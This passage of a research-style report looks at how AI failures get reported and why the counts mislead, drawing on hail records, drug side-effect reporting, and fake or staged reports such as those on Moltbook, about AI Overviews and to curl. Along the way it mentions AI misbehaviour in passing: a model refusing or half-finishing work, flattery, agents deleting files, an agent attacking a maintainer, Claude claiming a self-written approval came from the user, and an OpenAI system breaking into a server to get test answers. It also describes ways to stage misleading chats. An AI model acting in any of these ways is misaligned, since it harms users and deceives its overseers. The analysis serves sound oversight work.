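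A second wave of complaints came that winter, when users said GPT-4 had become "lazy" and was refusing work or leaving it half done. OpenAI (2023) replied on December 8 that it hadn't updated the model since November 11. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable, it added that a fault might affect only some prompts and take customers and employees a long time to notice, so the lack of a recent update didn't rule one out.

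Users proposed that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people slack off in December. One developer found that answers were about 5 percent shorter when the prompt gave the month as December instead of May, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result. In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). His remark suggests that there had been something to fix, but it doesn't identify a cause, and the case is best treated as unresolved.

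### The Codex investigation

In the most informative disputed case, complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, increased after OpenAI launched a new model for it on September 15, 2025. OpenAI's usage figures and its staff's own experience showed no decline, but the company assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they found no large fault that could explain a steady decline.

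In its search, OpenAI moved its employees to the same setup as its customers and changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that produced it. The company also reviewed more than 100 reports a day, tested each type of hardware, and looked for anything that predicted when users stopped using the product.

They found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex also lost accuracy when it summarised a long conversation several times to free up space, which happened in more sessions over time. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users were also building more complicated setups, which can hurt performance without any change to Codex.

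Users had also complained of slowness, but OpenAI's data showed that response times had improved overall. One undated forum post, *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, reports that steps that had taken 2 minutes took 20 after an update, which is specific enough for engineers to check. *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading* is less specific. It opens with "Maybe it's me" and describes answers that had become vague.

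The investigation missed at least one real cause of slowness. On October 1 OpenAI released a version of Codex with a security measure that removed certain settings whenever Codex ran another program. Some users' programs needed those settings to find fast mathematical software or use the graphics chip, and without them the programs switched to slower methods without warning. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, measured an elevenfold slowdown in one test and estimates that the worst cases were 100 to 300 times slower. Fitch reported the fault with a reproducible example on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

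Fitch's page is also an advertisement to recruiters, so its larger claims deserve some caution, but OpenAI credited the report in its release notes. The fault affected only certain setups and began two weeks after the complaints did, so it can't explain all of them. But it shows how a developer's records can look normal when a user's complaint is correct. The delay was in programs that Codex ran for the user, and measurements of OpenAI's own servers may not have included it, so the October finding of no fault should have been treated as provisional.

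### What the confirmed cases leave out

Anthropic's two postmortems and OpenAI's account of sycophancy may make users look like better detectors of failures than they are, because companies mostly write such accounts when they have found something. Three confirmed waves of complaint would be an impressive record out of four but a poor one out of forty, and nobody outside the companies knows how many waves there have been.

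The published cases also understate how often tests find faults first. When an evaluation catches a fault before release, users never encounter it and the company has little reason to write about it, so most of the faults on the public record are ones the tests missed.

A confirmed fault may have little to do with the complaints that led to its discovery. A strong team that spends a week searching a large system will probably find some bugs even if no one has complained. The language-switching bug affected under 0.25 percent of sessions, so it could account for only a small part of the discontent with Codex.

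A developer could test whether a fault led to complaints by checking how many of the people who complained had been affected by it. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had a message misrouted in the summer of 2025. If misrouting had nothing to do with the complaints, about 30 percent of the people who complained would have been affected too. If the share was 60 percent, misrouting probably caused many of the complaints. The developer would have to compare people who used Claude about equally often, because heavy users are more likely both to encounter a fault and to complain. Anthropic has published the share of users affected but not their share of the complaints.

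To show how often users are right, and how often they are first, a developer would have to publish a continuous record with at least the following:

- Every wave of complaints that passes a threshold fixed in advance, with the dates, the symptoms, the tests the company ran and the outcome, including "nothing found". Later discoveries such as Fitch's would change the outcome.
- Every significant fault, including those that tests caught before release and those that nobody complained about, with the date of the first internal warning and the first user report.
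- A dated list of changes to the model, its instructions, the product and the servers.
- The complaint rates of users who met each fault and of similar users who didn't.
- The results of equally thorough searches in a few randomly chosen quiet weeks.

Companies would be least likely to agree to the quiet weeks, because these would take good engineers away from other work when no customer was complaining. But they are the only way to learn whether a week like the one OpenAI spent on Codex finds more faults during a wave of complaints than at other times. The threshold would have to allow for growth in use and for publicity, either of which can produce a wave of complaints without any new fault.

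## Does the number of reports follow the number of failures?

To judge whether a wave of complaints is unusual, a developer needs to know how much the number of complaints can change when the number of failures hasn't. US hail records are a good guide because reporting changed greatly over the decades they cover. The annual number of severe hail reports rose from fewer than 350 in 1955 to more than 12,500 in 2002. In *The Frequency of Large Hail over the Contiguous United States*, Schaefer, Levit and colleagues attribute most of this 36-fold growth to changes in society and in the weather service rather than in the hail itself.

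### Why US hail reports grew

In 1977 and 1978, nobody reported a severe storm in 94 percent of the areas where the National Weather Service had issued severe thunderstorm warnings. The service then began checking systematically whether reports confirmed its warnings, which gave local offices good reason to look for hail wherever they had issued a warning. This checking was one reason the average number of reports rose from about 1,100 a year in the late 1970s to almost 2,500 in the early 1980s.

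Better radar had a similar effect. It led to more warnings, which prompted the public to look out for hail, and it showed forecasters which places to ask about. Annual reports rose by almost 1,400 between 1993 and 1995, while the service was installing Doppler radar. If an AI developer improved its monitoring and then contacted the customers it thought were affected, it would also receive more reports, even if the model was no worse.

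Population growth, mobile phones and networks of trained spotters added to the rise. In *The Characteristics of United States Hail Reports*, Allen and Tippett (2015) studied 266,282 reports from 1955 to 2014 and found that three quarters came from the last 20 of those years. To reduce the effect of extra observers, they divided the country into squares 80 kilometres wide and counted "hail days". A square gets one hail day for each day with at least one hail report, however many people report it. Reports rose, but hail days showed no national trend over the last 25 years of the record.

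A developer could similarly count the days on which at least one user of a given product version reported a given symptom. A hundred complaints prompted by a viral post on the same day would then add no more to the count than one complaint. But the count would also barely change if a fault spread from ten customers to ten thousand.

### What affects the reporting rate

A failure gets reported only if somebody is there to see it. An observer on the Great Plains can often see a tornado from 10 or 20 miles away, but someone reporting hail usually has to be under the storm or arrive soon afterwards. In the Texas Panhandle, hail reports increasingly cluster along roads, even though the population of most counties there has been falling. Allen and Tippett suggest that storm chasers and drivers with mobile phones are responsible. Dividing reports by the number of residents wouldn't correct for either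 group.

The Loss of Control Observatory's reliance on X may have a similar effect. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think this could lead it to over-represent coding agents and under-represent consumer chatbots and systems used in healthcare, education and government. A hospital's chatbot could fail as often as a coding agent but hardly appear in the count.

Observers also have to recognise what they see. In the first 19 years of the US records, they reported nickel-sized hail only 39 times. By 2002, after weather offices had started asking people to compare hailstones with coins, more than 14 percent of severe hail reports described nickel-sized stones. Offices in Oklahoma were so keen on this comparison that the state supplied over a fifth of all nickel-sized reports from 1985 to 1996.

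Some AI failures may be missing from public reports for the same reason. Laboratory researchers have documented models whose stated reasoning differs from the process that produced their answers. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of this on X, possibly because it is hard for ordinary users to notice. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a failure doesn't happen.

People may recognise a failure but not think it worth reporting. In 2010 the weather service raised its threshold for severe hail from three quarters of an inch to one inch, partly because stakeholders thought smaller stones posed little risk. But in interviews presented in *USA Hail Reporting* (Childs, 2020), farmers said that small hail driven by strong wind can do more damage than larger stones falling straight down. AI users also judge which failures matter, and are more likely to post about an agent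 that deletes their files than one that slightly misstates a source. The ChatGPT users who were pleased with flattering answers had no reason to complain.

The number of reports also depends on the effort and risk of reporting. Police supplied about 20 percent of US hail reports each year until 2003, but less than 5 percent by 2014. Around Atlanta, county and state officials supplied about half the reports. Allen and Tippett found this pattern nowhere else and think it may reflect a local agreement. A few organisations can therefore change a region's count by changing their habits. Similarly, employers can lower the number of AI failure reports by forbidding their staff to share transcripts.

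Publicity can affect all of these at once. People who see it learn what to look for and how to describe what they find, become convinced that it matters, and often find out where to complain.

### Golf balls and sabotage

Hailstones come in every size, but 98 percent of the reports that Schaefer and colleagues examined (152,046 of 154,702) give one of ten sizes. People usually compare a hailstone with a coin or a ball rather than measure it with calipers. Golf-ball hail, at 1.75 inches, is the second most commonly reported size, with more reports than all larger sizes combined. Schaefer and colleagues question whether hail of two inches or more is really that rare.

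Even the official reference objects were unreliable. For many years forecasters treated a dime as three quarters of an inch wide, the minimum for severe hail at the time. A dime is one sixteenth of an inch smaller, so accurate reports of dime-sized hail were counted as severe even though the stones were too small.

People describe AI failures with familiar words, much as hail spotters compare hailstones to golf balls. In the winter of 2023 users called GPT-4 "lazy", and in November 2026 they accused Claude of "sabotage". Both words cover many kinds of failure. A user whose coding agent leaves a task half done could honestly use either word, and would probably use whichever was in the news. A chart of complaints that mention sabotage would therefore reflect the word's popularity as well as how often models made unwanted changes.

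The Observatory is less exposed to this problem because Claude scores the behaviour in a post, not the user's label for it. But a post must first match the Observatory's search terms. If users switch from a word that isn't on the list to one that is, the count can rise without any change in the models.

Official categories can also influence reports. After the 2010 change in the severe hail threshold, the number of days with reported hail below one inch fell by half to two thirds. That was to be expected, since weather offices no longer needed those reports to confirm a warning. But the number of days with reported hail of at least one inch rose sharply. Allen and Tippett suspect that people were rounding sizes up, by perhaps a quarter to half an inch, so that the reports would still confirm warnings.

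OpenAI's bug bounty could create a similar incentive because it requires some attacks to work at least half the time. A researcher whose attack worked in four of ten attempts might be tempted to run ten more and submit the better set. Allen and Tippett advise hail researchers to use size thresholds well away from the official one, and want observers to photograph each hailstone beside a ruler or common object. For an AI failure, the closest equivalent to the ruler is a plain record of the user's instruction and the model's action. On a report form, the fields for both should come before any question about whether the user considers the failure "sabotage".

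### Does attention explain the Observatory's rise?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the 4.9-fold rise in incidents with the 1.7-fold rise in screened posts, from 31,159 in the first 32 days of their study to 53,449 in the last 32. If the later posts had been as likely as the earlier ones to contain a credible incident, the last period would have produced about 110. The Observatory found 319, so the growth in posts does not explain roughly 210 of them.

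This is good evidence that the extra incidents didn't come just from people posting more of the same. But attention can also change what people post. A user who has seen others dismissed for lack of evidence may attach the whole exchange instead of one alarming line, which could raise the post's score from 4 to 5, so that it counts as an incident. This could explain all 210 extra incidents if only about four in every thousand screened posts crossed the threshold for this reason.

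The trend also depends on what incidents are compared with. The OECD says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. On X, incidents rose from 0.04 to 0.17 percent of negative posts about AI. The two sources cover different kinds of harm, so both trends could be real. Neither comparison measures how much people were using AI.

Agent use was almost certainly growing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list ten widely used models and agent frameworks released between November 2025 and March 2026. They include OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and four models released in February, when incidents rose most. The table lists the main explanations and the data that would help distinguish them.

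| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| People used agents more | A steady number of incidents per session | Monthly session counts from developers, by product |
| Users posted better screenshots | Fewer posts scoring 3 or 4 for each one scoring 5 or more | Monthly counts at every score, including those below the threshold |
| New products gave agents more freedom or access | A rise mostly among products launched after October 2025 | Incidents and sessions by product and version |
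| Models became more inclined to misbehave | More failures by newer models on identical tasks | Tests of old and new models with the same tools and permissions |
| Publicity made users more willing to post | A jump within days of a major story, including reports of older failures | Daily counts, with the dates of both the failure and the post |

Outsiders could collect some of this themselves. CoCoRaHS, a volunteer weather network, takes reports from fixed stations, and its hail data have less population bias than the official database, according to Childs. Researchers could recruit a fixed panel of AI users and ask them to record every agent session for a year, including those in which nothing went wrong. The panel would have to be large, since even CoCoRaHS, with more than 40,000 hail reports, has too few for firm conclusions about trends.

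More use and new products probably explain much of the rise up to March 2026, but they don't explain the fall that followed. The Observatory's daily rate had roughly halved by June, and agent use is very unlikely to have halved too. If the method stayed the same, something else can change the count by a factor of about two. This could be publicity, a change in people's posting habits, or companies fixing a few troublesome products. The original rise was only 2.9 times greater than the rise in related posts, so a twofold effect could explain much of the difference.

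Publicity is a particularly plausible explanation for July, when the monthly count rose from 158 to 306. A major story began on July 16, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The story was about an OpenAI system that broke into another company's server to get the answers to a cybersecurity test (Newport, *Has AI Gone Rogue?*). Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models on July 30 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), too late to have much effect on the month's total.

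Daily figures would help test whether publicity caused the increase. If incidents continued at June's rate for the first 15 days of July, about 79 would have occurred in that time. The remaining 227 would have come in the next 16 days, at about 14 a day. A jump like that would point strongly to publicity, while a steady rise from the start of July would point to another cause.

The share of incidents with more serious consequences also grew in July, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). This is some evidence that July's incidents were not just minor cases that the news prompted people to report. But stories about AI systems hacking companies might encourage people to report serious cases in particular.

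### Comparing kinds of report when use is unknown

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took each drug. One method they use is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share for other drugs. In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis described its use on reports from Britain's Yellow Card scheme.

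For AI models, the reports can go into a table like this:

| | Reports of the failure of interest | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | a | b |
| **Model B** | c | d |

The ratio is then:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Suppose 60 of Model A's 1,000 reports and 100 of Model B's 5,000 reports are about deleted files. Deletions make up 6 percent of A's reports and 2 percent of B's, a ratio of 3. The 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio, accounting only for chance, is about 2.2 to 4.1.

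B has more deletion reports in total, but it may also have many more users. The ratio avoids that problem. If A had twice as many users, or if its users were twice as likely to report any failure they noticed, its deletion reports and its other reports would both double, other things being equal. Deletion reports would still make up 6 percent of A's reports.

Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4 suggested that the result was unlikely to be chance. They applied these criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals. About 70 percent were known side effects, which shows that the method finds real ones. Another 13 percent were probably due to the patients' underlying diseases, and 17 percent needed further investigation.

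AI reports can contain signals like those caused by disease. If people use Model A mostly for programming and Model B mostly for conversation, A will have many more opportunities to delete files. A's ratio could be high even if it is no more likely than B to delete files by mistake on the same task. Comparing only reports from coding sessions would help.

The ratio also doesn't measure a model's overall reliability. If A failed twice as often as B in every way, the mix of reports would be the same for both models and the ratio would be 1. And if A's developer fixed half of its other faults, the ratio for deletions would rise from 3 to about 5.7 even though the number of deletions stayed the same.

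The Observatory could use this method on its existing data by checking whether deletions make up an unusually large share of the incidents for one company's agents. If they do, testers would have a useful lead.

### How publicity distorts the ratio

The proportional reporting ratio stays about the same when publicity raises all reports about a model by the same proportion, but news stories rarely have that effect. The next table shows how the ratio for deleted files could change after three different stories, assuming that neither model's failure rate changes.

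| Situation | Model A: deletion reports / all reports | Model B: deletion reports / all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any story | 60 / 1,000 | 100 / 5,000 | 3.0 |
| A viral post about Model A deleting a database makes its users four times as likely to report deletions | 240 / 1,180 | 100 / 5,000 | 10.2 |
| A story about AI agents in general does the same for users of both models | 240 / 1,180 | 400 / 5,300 | 2.7 |
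| A story about Model A flattering its users brings 1,000 extra reports of flattery | 60 / 2,000 | 100 / 5,000 | 1.5 |

The viral post makes A look about ten times worse than B, though A has not changed. The story about flattery is more dangerous because it hides a signal. A's users still report 60 deletions, but the extra complaints make deletions a smaller share of A's reports, and the ratio falls below the usual threshold of 2. Someone screening for deletions would then miss a difference that was clear a month earlier.

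Medicine has had cases of this kind. In New Zealand, the maker of a thyroid drug called Eltroxin changed the tablets' inactive ingredients in 2007. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie describe in *Thyroxine* (2009) how reports of side effects went from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, amid heavy media coverage. Faasse and colleagues later found that after television coverage, reports of the symptoms it mentioned rose more than reports of other symptoms. Some patients may have had trouble with the new tablets, but the coverage clearly affected what people reported.

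A developer can limit the effect of publicity by recording the date of every report and calculating the ratio separately before and after a major story. If A's ratio for deletions was already 3 before the viral post, the developer had a reason to investigate that didn't depend on the publicity. If the ratio was 1 before and 10 after, the developer should check its own records before concluding that the model has changed. It should also recalculate the ratio without the publicised kind of failure, so that 1,000 complaints about flattery don't hide a problem with deletions.

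### How many drug reactions go unreported

Drug regulators have had decades to encourage reporting, yet they never hear about most side effects. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). The studies compared reports with other evidence, such as hospital records, and the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 percent.

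The studies varied too much to justify multiplying every count by 17. In the middle half of them, between 82 and 98 percent of reactions went unreported, so the multiplier would range from about 6 to 50. The effect of severity also varied. In some studies of general practice, doctors were more likely to report serious reactions, with a median of 80 percent unreported instead of 95 percent. In several hospital studies, about 95 percent of serious reactions still went unreported.

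AI developers shouldn't apply the 94 percent figure to their own reports. Doctors can spend years learning to recognise side effects and have a professional duty to look for them, while AI users may have no such training and not know where to send a report. But a user can complain about a chatbot with one click. The reporting rate for AI failures could therefore be well above or below 6 percent, and it probably differs enormously between failures such as a deleted database and an invented search result.

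## Can deliberate false reports be kept out?

Reporting bias can distort a count even when everyone is honest, but some people also send false reports deliberately. Their reasons vary widely, so a defence that stops one kind of false report may have no effect on another.

| Kind of false report | What the reporter gains | What often gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | Amusement, for almost no effort | An extreme claim, often at an implausible time |
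| Attention-seeking fabrication | Followers, or a point in an argument | A screenshot of an exchange that nobody else can find |
| Staged conversation | The same, with real output to show | Missing instructions or earlier messages |
| Commercial or political campaign | Sales, or damage to a rival | A product or cause to promote, or several accounts acting within seconds of each other |
| Flood of machine-written reports | Many cheap chances at a reward | Long, polished text about things that don't exist |

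### Tennis-ball hail and the hidden button

The Swiss weather app receives many joke reports. In September 2017 the weather office replaced the app's top hail size category, "larger than a five-franc coin", with two others, golf ball and tennis ball. Barras and colleagues explain that the tennis-ball category is mainly meant to catch suspicious reports. Honest users hardly ever need it because hail that big is so rare, and jokers tend to pick the most absurd option.

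The filters removed a large share of the reports in both new categories, mostly ones sent in the winter half of the year. But more tennis-ball than golf-ball reports remained. Since larger hail is rarer, many of the remaining reports were probably jokes too. They may have passed because they were sent during real thunderstorms, and the radar filter checks only whether there was a storm nearby, not whether it could have produced hail of that size.

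An AI report form could have a similar top category. The developer should check the reports in it first instead of deleting them all, because a true one might be the most important report it receives all year.

From September 2017 to July 2020, the weather office also made the reporting button harder to find, to see whether this would reduce fake and joke reports. Kopp and colleagues say that the quality of the reports improved but their number fell sharply. The improvement suggests that jokers gave up more readily than honest users, although the new size categories arrived in the same month as the button change and may also have helped.

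A developer that hid its feedback button would probably get fewer joke reports, but also fewer true ones. Hiding the button would also make the trend in reports unreliable, because the count would drop when the button disappeared and jump when it came back, even if the model never changed.

### The faked AI Overviews of May 2024

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for everyone in the United States. People soon shared screenshots of absurd and dangerous answers. In its statement on the episode, *AI Overviews*, Google says that "a very large number" of the screenshots were fakes. It says the feature never gave the harmful advice that some of them showed about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. The Associated Press, in a story carried by SHOOTonline, reported that a few of the fakes had spread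 widely.

Other screenshots were real. The feature suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. It also answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google noted that practically nobody had asked this before the screenshots spread, and that some people seemed to be inventing nonsensical searches to produce errors. Even if the search was contrived, the report was accurate because the answer did appear, and Google wanted to correct it.

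Google advised anyone who saw one of these screenshots to run the search themselves. This is a good check on the day, but it soon becomes unreliable. Google was taking down answers that broke its policies and had made more than a dozen technical changes, so an error that a user had honestly reported might not reappear a week later. By then, only Google could check what the feature had shown.

### Staged posts on Moltbook

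Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Humans were only supposed to watch, but they soon began sharing screenshots of agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and proposed a secret language. The screenshots worked much like user reports, because many people took them as evidence of AI misbehaviour. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one researcher investigated the three most viral screenshots about agents communicating privately. Two were traced to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

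Some posts were real but staged. According to Daily Dot, one user published screenshots showing how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". The bot did write the plan, so no check of the text would find anything wrong. But a report that presents the plan as the bot's own idea is false.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate staged posts from spontaneous ones by their timing. Most of the agents ran on software that woke them on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at regular intervals, while one that a person keeps prompting should not. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

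coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts after an hour, again ten minutes later and then not for 20 hours scores well over 1. Li counts accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 percent were autonomous by this measure, 55 percent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

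Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes and found that none was clearly autonomous. This is fairly weak evidence of human involvement, because only four of the six accounts could be classified by timing, and four accounts picked at random from the sample would have had about a 50 percent chance of including no autonomous ones. A person can also schedule prompts at regular intervals, so timing is an imperfect test of autonomy. Li also describes a security hole that let people post as any agent they liked, which is better evidence of human involvement.

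The timing analysis was much more convincing for a coordinated campaign. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of the total, nearly all of them on February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Their comments varied more in wording than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for copied text would have missed them. An incident database that merges reports only if their wording is similar would be vulnerable to the same kind of campaign.

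### Machine-written reports at curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and games consoles. Its security reports are about flaws in curl, not failures of AI models, but its maintainers have documented what happens when writing a plausible report takes almost no effort. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. About one in six reports once described a real security flaw, but by the time of the talk only roughly one in 20 or 30 did.

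One report from May 2025 described a function that didn't exist in curl. It came with a demonstration of the attack and fake output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program run. The report looked credible, and Stenberg spent far too long on it.

Stenberg thinks many people who send such reports believe that a chatbot will find a real flaw if they ask it to, so their false reports are honest mistakes. But curl also paid between $500 and $10,000 for a real flaw, and its maintainers concluded that the money led people to invent problems "in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Stenberg said the money was why every report was labelled critical. Curl hadn't published a high-severity flaw since October 2023, so a "critical" report, like a report of tennis-ball hail, claimed something rare.

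The project tried several defences:

- It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it.
- It banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day.
- It shamed them publicly, which helped somewhat.
- It stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. A few days later, Stenberg said the early data suggested that this might not make much difference.

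Junk reports to curl then largely disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported in April that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15 or 16 percent of them described confirmed vulnerabilities. Almost all the reporters were still using AI. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The change in tooling probably explains most of the improvement, although curl had also stopped paying reporters and had switched reporting platforms twice in those weeks.

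A filter that rejected machine-written reports would therefore have become much more harmful over time. In 2025 curl was receiving roughly 15 reports a month. If one in 20 or 30 was real, rejecting everything written with AI would have discarded at most one real vulnerability every month or two. By the time of Stenberg's later post *ignore the slop*, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and every one involved AI. At the confirmation rate he gave in April, the same filter would have discarded four or five real vulnerabilities a month.

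Other organisations were still struggling months later. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting one type of report in its open-source bounty programme after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had warned in March about invented bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Part of the difference may be that Google was offering rewards and curl no longer was.

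### What a screenshot or share link can prove

Image checks look for signs of editing and can catch clumsy fakes. But anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and then take a real, unedited screenshot of it. Checking the details of a report is often more useful. A developer can quickly find out whether the model named in the report was available on that date, just as curl's maintainers could look for the missing function.

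Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that share links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is reasonable if it means the text of the conversation, but a link to an authentic conversation can still mislead in several ways:

- **Hidden instructions.** Many chatbots let users save standing instructions or remember earlier chats, and the shared copy may not include these. A user could tell the chatbot in advance to act as a villain and then ask it an innocent question.
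- **Planted material.** A user can upload a file that tells the model to misbehave and then share the conversation without the file.
- **Repeated attempts.** A user can ask again until the model gives a bad answer. If it fails 1 percent of the time, 200 attempts give an 87 percent chance of at least one failure. That failure is real, but a user who says it happened on the first try is misleading everyone about how common it is.
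- **A false story.** The post that accompanies the link can misstate what the user wanted or what happened afterwards.

In the Loss of Control Observatory's strongest case, an agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post. The case depends partly on ruling out that the agent's owner secretly told it to do so. The instructions the owner released are good evidence against staging, but the owner chose what to release and could have left out a separate message asking for the post.

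Developers can solve much of this by matching a conversation identifier to their records, which lets them confirm the text and see the instructions and files that came before it. In another of the Observatory's cases, Claude apparently wrote a message approving its own deployment of a website and then said that the user had written it. Nobody could tell from a screenshot who wrote the message, but the developer's records should show it. Records can't show why a user wrote something, though, and they may have expired.

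Outsiders still have to trust the developer. A developer could reduce this problem by adding a digital signature to each exported conversation. The signature is a code computed from the exact text with a secret key, and anyone can check it using the developer's public key. If someone changes a single word, the check fails. The signed record would need to include the model version, the time, any standing instructions and files, and how many times the user asked for a new answer. Users could remove private material if the record showed that something was missing. Signatures wouldn't stop people from staging conversations, but they would make the staging much easier to see.

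### Filters that everyone can read

A filter is harder to defend once people know how it works. The Observatory has published the full prompt that Claude uses to score posts. This is good for science, but a faker could run the same prompt on a false report and revise the report until it scored 7. Because Claude scores consistently, the report would probably score 7 in the Observatory's system too.

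The Swiss radar filter is also public, but knowing the rule doesn't much help someone sending a false report, because they still have to wait for a storm. Server records offer the same protection, since a faker may know that the developer will look up the conversation but can't add a fake one to the records. So a filter that judges only the report will probably get worse as the rewards for fooling it grow, while one that checks the report against independent data should hold up much better.

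### Reporter history, account limits and reproduction

Some software projects filter reports by who sends them. Node.js, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, received more than 30 reports in a month, more than its security team could handle (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). The project began requiring reporters to have a minimum score on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, based on the quality of their past submissions. HackerOne gives people below a project's minimum three trial reports. If they use all three without success, they have to wait 90 days.

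The rule works best when the same people report often, but most hail reporters don't. The Swiss app's 59,020 reports came from 39,733 user IDs, or about 1.5 each. Someone whose files an AI agent has deleted will probably report it once and never again, so a developer that required a good record would exclude most of its witnesses. The developer would do better to use the record to decide which reports to read first.

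Limits on reports per account restrain honest people who report a lot but do little to stop someone who files false reports from many accounts. In June 2026 Apple limited the number of security reports that each researcher can have open at once. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) reports that researchers who reach the limit wait 30 days before filing again, though they can ask for a higher limit. This kind of limit may work well where an account is hard to replace. On Moltbook, about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, so a limit per agent would have achieved little.

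The best defence against a flood of machine-written reports is to require that each failure can be reproduced, provided the developer runs the test itself. Pasted output isn't enough, as the fake debugger session sent to curl shows. Stenberg says a working demonstration used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job and now takes "just a prompt or two", so an honest reporter can supply one with little effort.

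Repeating a reported conversation is a poor defence against staging, because anyone who includes the hidden instructions will get the same result. The developer should therefore run the test with and without any standing instructions and uploaded files. If the model misbehaves only when they are present, they probably caused the behaviour, though it is still a serious failure if a harmless-looking file makes an agent delete data. As the AI Overviews case shows, a developer that has already changed its product can't treat failure to reproduce the behaviour as proof that a report was fake.

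### When a true report is dismissed as fake

In May 2024, while fake AI Overviews were spreading, the real feature was misidentifying poisonous mushrooms and giving wrong advice about rattlesnake bites, according to the newsletter Indicator. Anyone who assumed that the worst screenshots were fake would have dismissed some of the most dangerous real answers.

Press coverage made that assumption more likely. The Decoder wrote that Google "now says most of the shared screenshots are fake". Google's statement refers to a very large number of fakes, which could still be a minority of the screenshots. The company also said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited answers, so it doesn't show how often the summaries were wrong.

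Dismissing a true report harms the person who sent it, who has already suffered the failure and now looks like a liar. It also harms later users, because nobody fixes the fault. With curl, those users would include almost everyone who owns a phone. Stenberg argues that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would betray curl's users. But accepting every report burdens developers, and he says the volume of reports is putting his small team of maintainers under severe strain.

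Reputation rules make reporting harder for honest newcomers. Node.js at first let new researchers submit a limited number of reports through HackerOne. In February 2026 it closed that route to anyone without a score and told them to contact its security team on Slack instead. A determined security researcher will probably make that extra effort, but ordinary chatbot users probably wouldn't if they faced a similar rule.

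A developer can spare itself some embarrassment, at least at first, by calling a damaging report fake, so it should say what it checked before doing so. "We searched our records for this conversation and it doesn't exist" is a strong statement that an auditor could test. If the records have expired or the report has no identifier, the developer knows only that it can't verify the report, and a database should keep the report as unconfirmed in case someone else describes the same thing.

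## Can the underlying failure rate be estimated?

A developer could remove every false report and still not know how often its model fails. The expected number of true reports is the number of failures multiplied by the reporting rate, and many combinations of the two give the same product. Suppose users send 100 true reports in a month with 1,000,000 conversations. Every row of this table fits that count equally well.

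| Underlying failure rate | Failures | Reporting rate | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.2% | 100 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more reports don't solve it. A year with 1,200 reports would give a more precise estimate of the product of the two rates, but the top and bottom rows would still fit equally well, even though their failure rates differ 500-fold. Solving the problem requires other information about either the failures or the reporting.

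### Tornadoes that nobody reported

A part of the United States with few tornado reports may have few tornadoes, or few people to report them. Researchers have long tried to tell which. In *Population influences on tornado reports in the United States*, Anderson, Wikle and colleagues (2007) corrected for population with a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it. In *Adjusted Tornado Probabilities*, Widen, Elsner and colleagues (2013) corrected for distance from the nearest town instead.

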